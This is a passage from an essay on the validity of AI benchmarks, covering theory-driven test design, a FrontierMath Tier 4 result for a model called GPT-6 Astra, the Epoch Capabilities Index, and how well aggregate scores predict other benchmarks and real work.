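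Their framework requires a definition but doesn't say which one to choose. Freiesleben suggests getting it from a theory, in four steps:

1. Describe how the ability relates to simple tasks and to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check its validity.
3. Combine the task scores into ability scores and compare their correlations with those the theory predicts.
4. If they don't match, revise either the benchmarks or the theory.

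For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Definition of AGI* also uses. A reasoning score would be a weighted average of scores on tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. In his example, this score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

This second prediction may well fail for AI. In Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and tests of emotional intelligence might follow the same pattern. Researchers would then have to decide whether the tests were bad or whether AI abilities relate to each other differently than human abilities do. Freiesleben thinks they should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems reasonable for now, but researchers who always blame the benchmarks would never find out if a theory of human abilities doesn't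 fit AI.

Researchers also have no agreed theory of AI abilities to start from. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants showed how far they agreed with controversial statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for AI, or on whether AI systems have such a property at all. The organisers warned of the "jingle fallacy", which is treating two different things as the same because they share a name.

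### GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, or all but one problem. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The claim that Astra solved these problems is well supported, but only because Epoch had corrected the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch published a second version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. With so many errors, a model could easily lose points for correct answers. A reader would also need to know how many attempts Astra had and which tools it could use to interpret the new score fully.

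Whether Astra would solve other problems of the same kind is less certain. If the 43 problems were a random sample, missing one would be consistent with a success rate from about 88% to nearly 100%. But mathematicians chose these problems partly because a program can check the answers, so the result applies at most to other problems of that type. The best evidence would be a score on a new set of such problems, written by different mathematicians after Astra's training ended.

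The benchmark's name suggests that it measures the ability to do mathematics at the research frontier. According to Wallach and colleagues, its creators describe what it measures in terms of "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". The benchmark covers only part of that ability, because research also includes choosing good questions, developing concepts and writing proofs, and a correct final answer shows none of these directly.

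Correlations with other tests provide mild evidence that Tier 4 measures something partly distinct. It contributed least to the general component among the 12 most important benchmarks in Epoch's 2025 analysis. But most models scored close to zero on Tier 4 at the time, which also lowers correlations. It can't provide much better evidence now, because the best models score close to 100%.

A claim that Astra will be useful to mathematicians needs evidence from their work. For example, researchers could give Astra to some mathematicians and an older model to others, then compare how many results they prove and how much time they lose on false leads. A score of 97.6% makes it plausible that the group using Astra would do better, but it can't show by how much. If mathematicians spend most of their time deciding which questions to ask, the benefit could be small.

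### Astra's value on the Epoch index

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. This number gives less information about which tasks the model solved than its FrontierMath score does. Based on the slopes and difficulties Epoch published for its two example benchmarks, a model with an ECI of 167 should score about 85% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. But these are predictions, and many different sets of actual scores could produce the same ECI.

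Under the simple model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, Astra's ECI of 167 corresponds to about 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Astra scored more than 20 percentage points higher. Part of its success may be specific to hard mathematics. The predicted curve may also be wrong near the top of the scale, or it may not fit the corrected problems.

ECI is better evidence about how Astra would do on other benchmarks, because it draws on many more kinds of task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses ECI to study the models in academic papers, groups its benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Two of the paper's results kept their direction when the Artificial Analysis index replaced ECI. This is some convergent evidence, although the two indices test many of the same skills. To predict Astra's score on a new benchmark, an analyst would also need to estimate the benchmark's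 difficulty by first testing other models on it.

ECI also covers a wide range of tests, so it is more reasonable to interpret it as a measure of general ability than to interpret a single mathematics benchmark that way. But wide coverage can't show that the scores have one cause, and the errors for Claude and Gemini models suggest that they don't. Astra's score of 167 is stronger evidence that it is good at a wide range of benchmark tasks than that it has a high level of a single general capability.

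The closest evidence about real work is the link between ECI and METR's time horizon. METR measures the horizon in hours of human work but calculates it from test tasks, so the link is still between two sets of tests.

### Predicting results outside the benchmarks

Zhu tested directly how well an aggregate predicts scores that were not used to calculate it. He left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, using 96 model configurations with complete scores. Here are the average results:

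| Used to predict the score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% |
| The average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The average predicted the economic benchmarks well, much better than release timing and scale did. Three factors predicted them slightly better than the average, so a single number leaves out some useful information. The three factors lost this advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted the scores less accurately. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so the improvement isn't evidence that economic ability is separate from academic ability.

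The 77% may be higher than a user should expect for an entirely new kind of work, since the eleven remaining benchmarks always included the other three economic ones. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of leaving out all four at once. He also notes that both of his tests use a single leaderboard and can't show whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a few of a model's benchmark scores can help predict the rest, and that the error falls quickly as more scores become available. This could save evaluators a lot of work, because developers now report dozens of results for each new model. But these predictions, like ADeLe's for unfamiliar tasks, use results on some benchmark tasks to estimate results on others. None of these studies compares an aggregate score with what happens when people use the models at work.

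Performance at work can differ from benchmark performance because some mistakes matter more than others. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and ignore the size of errors. Suppose model A gets 2% of invoices wrong by $10 each, and model B gets 1% wrong by $500 each. B has the higher score, but over 1,000 invoices its errors add up to $5,000, compared with $200 for A. The paper suggests that ignoring error size, together with contamination and uneven answer quality, may help explain why models that do well on benchmarks have disappointed companies that deployed them.

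METR's studies of software developers measure an outcome outside benchmarks. AI went from slowing the developers down to speeding them up while time horizons grew. This fits the idea that benchmark progress leads to useful work, but two estimates are too few to establish a relationship.

A stronger study would randomly assign several models with different ECI values to similar teams during the same months. If differences in ECI predicted differences in the teams' output, later release dates or improvements in how people use AI couldn't explain the result. The study would also show whether a 10-point gain in ECI corresponds to roughly the same gain in output at different levels of the scale.

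### Narrow claims, practical summaries or tests built from theory

Evaluators can respond to the gaps in the evidence by claiming only that a model solved certain tasks. Such claims are easy to check and don't require a definition of reasoning. But a company that wants help with its tax returns needs to know how a model will do on returns it wasn't tested on, and Salaudeen and colleagues consider it impractical to build a separate evaluation for every claim. If evaluators refuse to generalise, users will probably do it themselves, with less knowledge of the test's weaknesses.

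Another option is to use an aggregate such as ECI as a practical summary without claiming that it measures a trait. This takes little effort, requires no theory of AI abilities, and predicts other benchmark scores reasonably well. But much of its success may come from newer models being better at most things, which doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

A practical summary can also mislead governments. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk. An aggregate that predicts coding scores well may be a poor measure of risk, and regulators who treated it as a good one could impose strict duties on the wrong models.

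Building tests from a theory of the construct avoids some of these problems. Researchers can use the theory to decide in advance which tasks a test must include and which correlations would count against the theory, so they can learn from a failed prediction. The theory also gives users a reason to expect good results on tasks outside the test. The main difficulty is that no theory of AI abilities is widely accepted yet, and one borrowed from human psychology may be wrong for AI.

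A benchmark may also be nearly solved before researchers can develop a theory of the ability, build tests for each part of the theory and check the correlations. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. However, a good theory could outlast any single benchmark, because researchers could use it to write harder questions about the same ability. Builders who start with the questions instead of a theory have to argue again that each new version still measures the same thing.

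Salaudeen and colleagues recommend demanding stronger evidence when a wrong claim could cause more harm, so a claim about reasoning in puzzle games needs less support than one about reasoning in medical triage. A company may be able to shortlist models by an aggregate score, but it should then test the leading ones on a sample of its own work. A hospital considering a model for triage would need results from real triage, but even a large trial would include few patients with any given rare condition. For those patients, the hospital would have to rely partly on evidence that the model has a more general ability to recognise when a patient is in danger.
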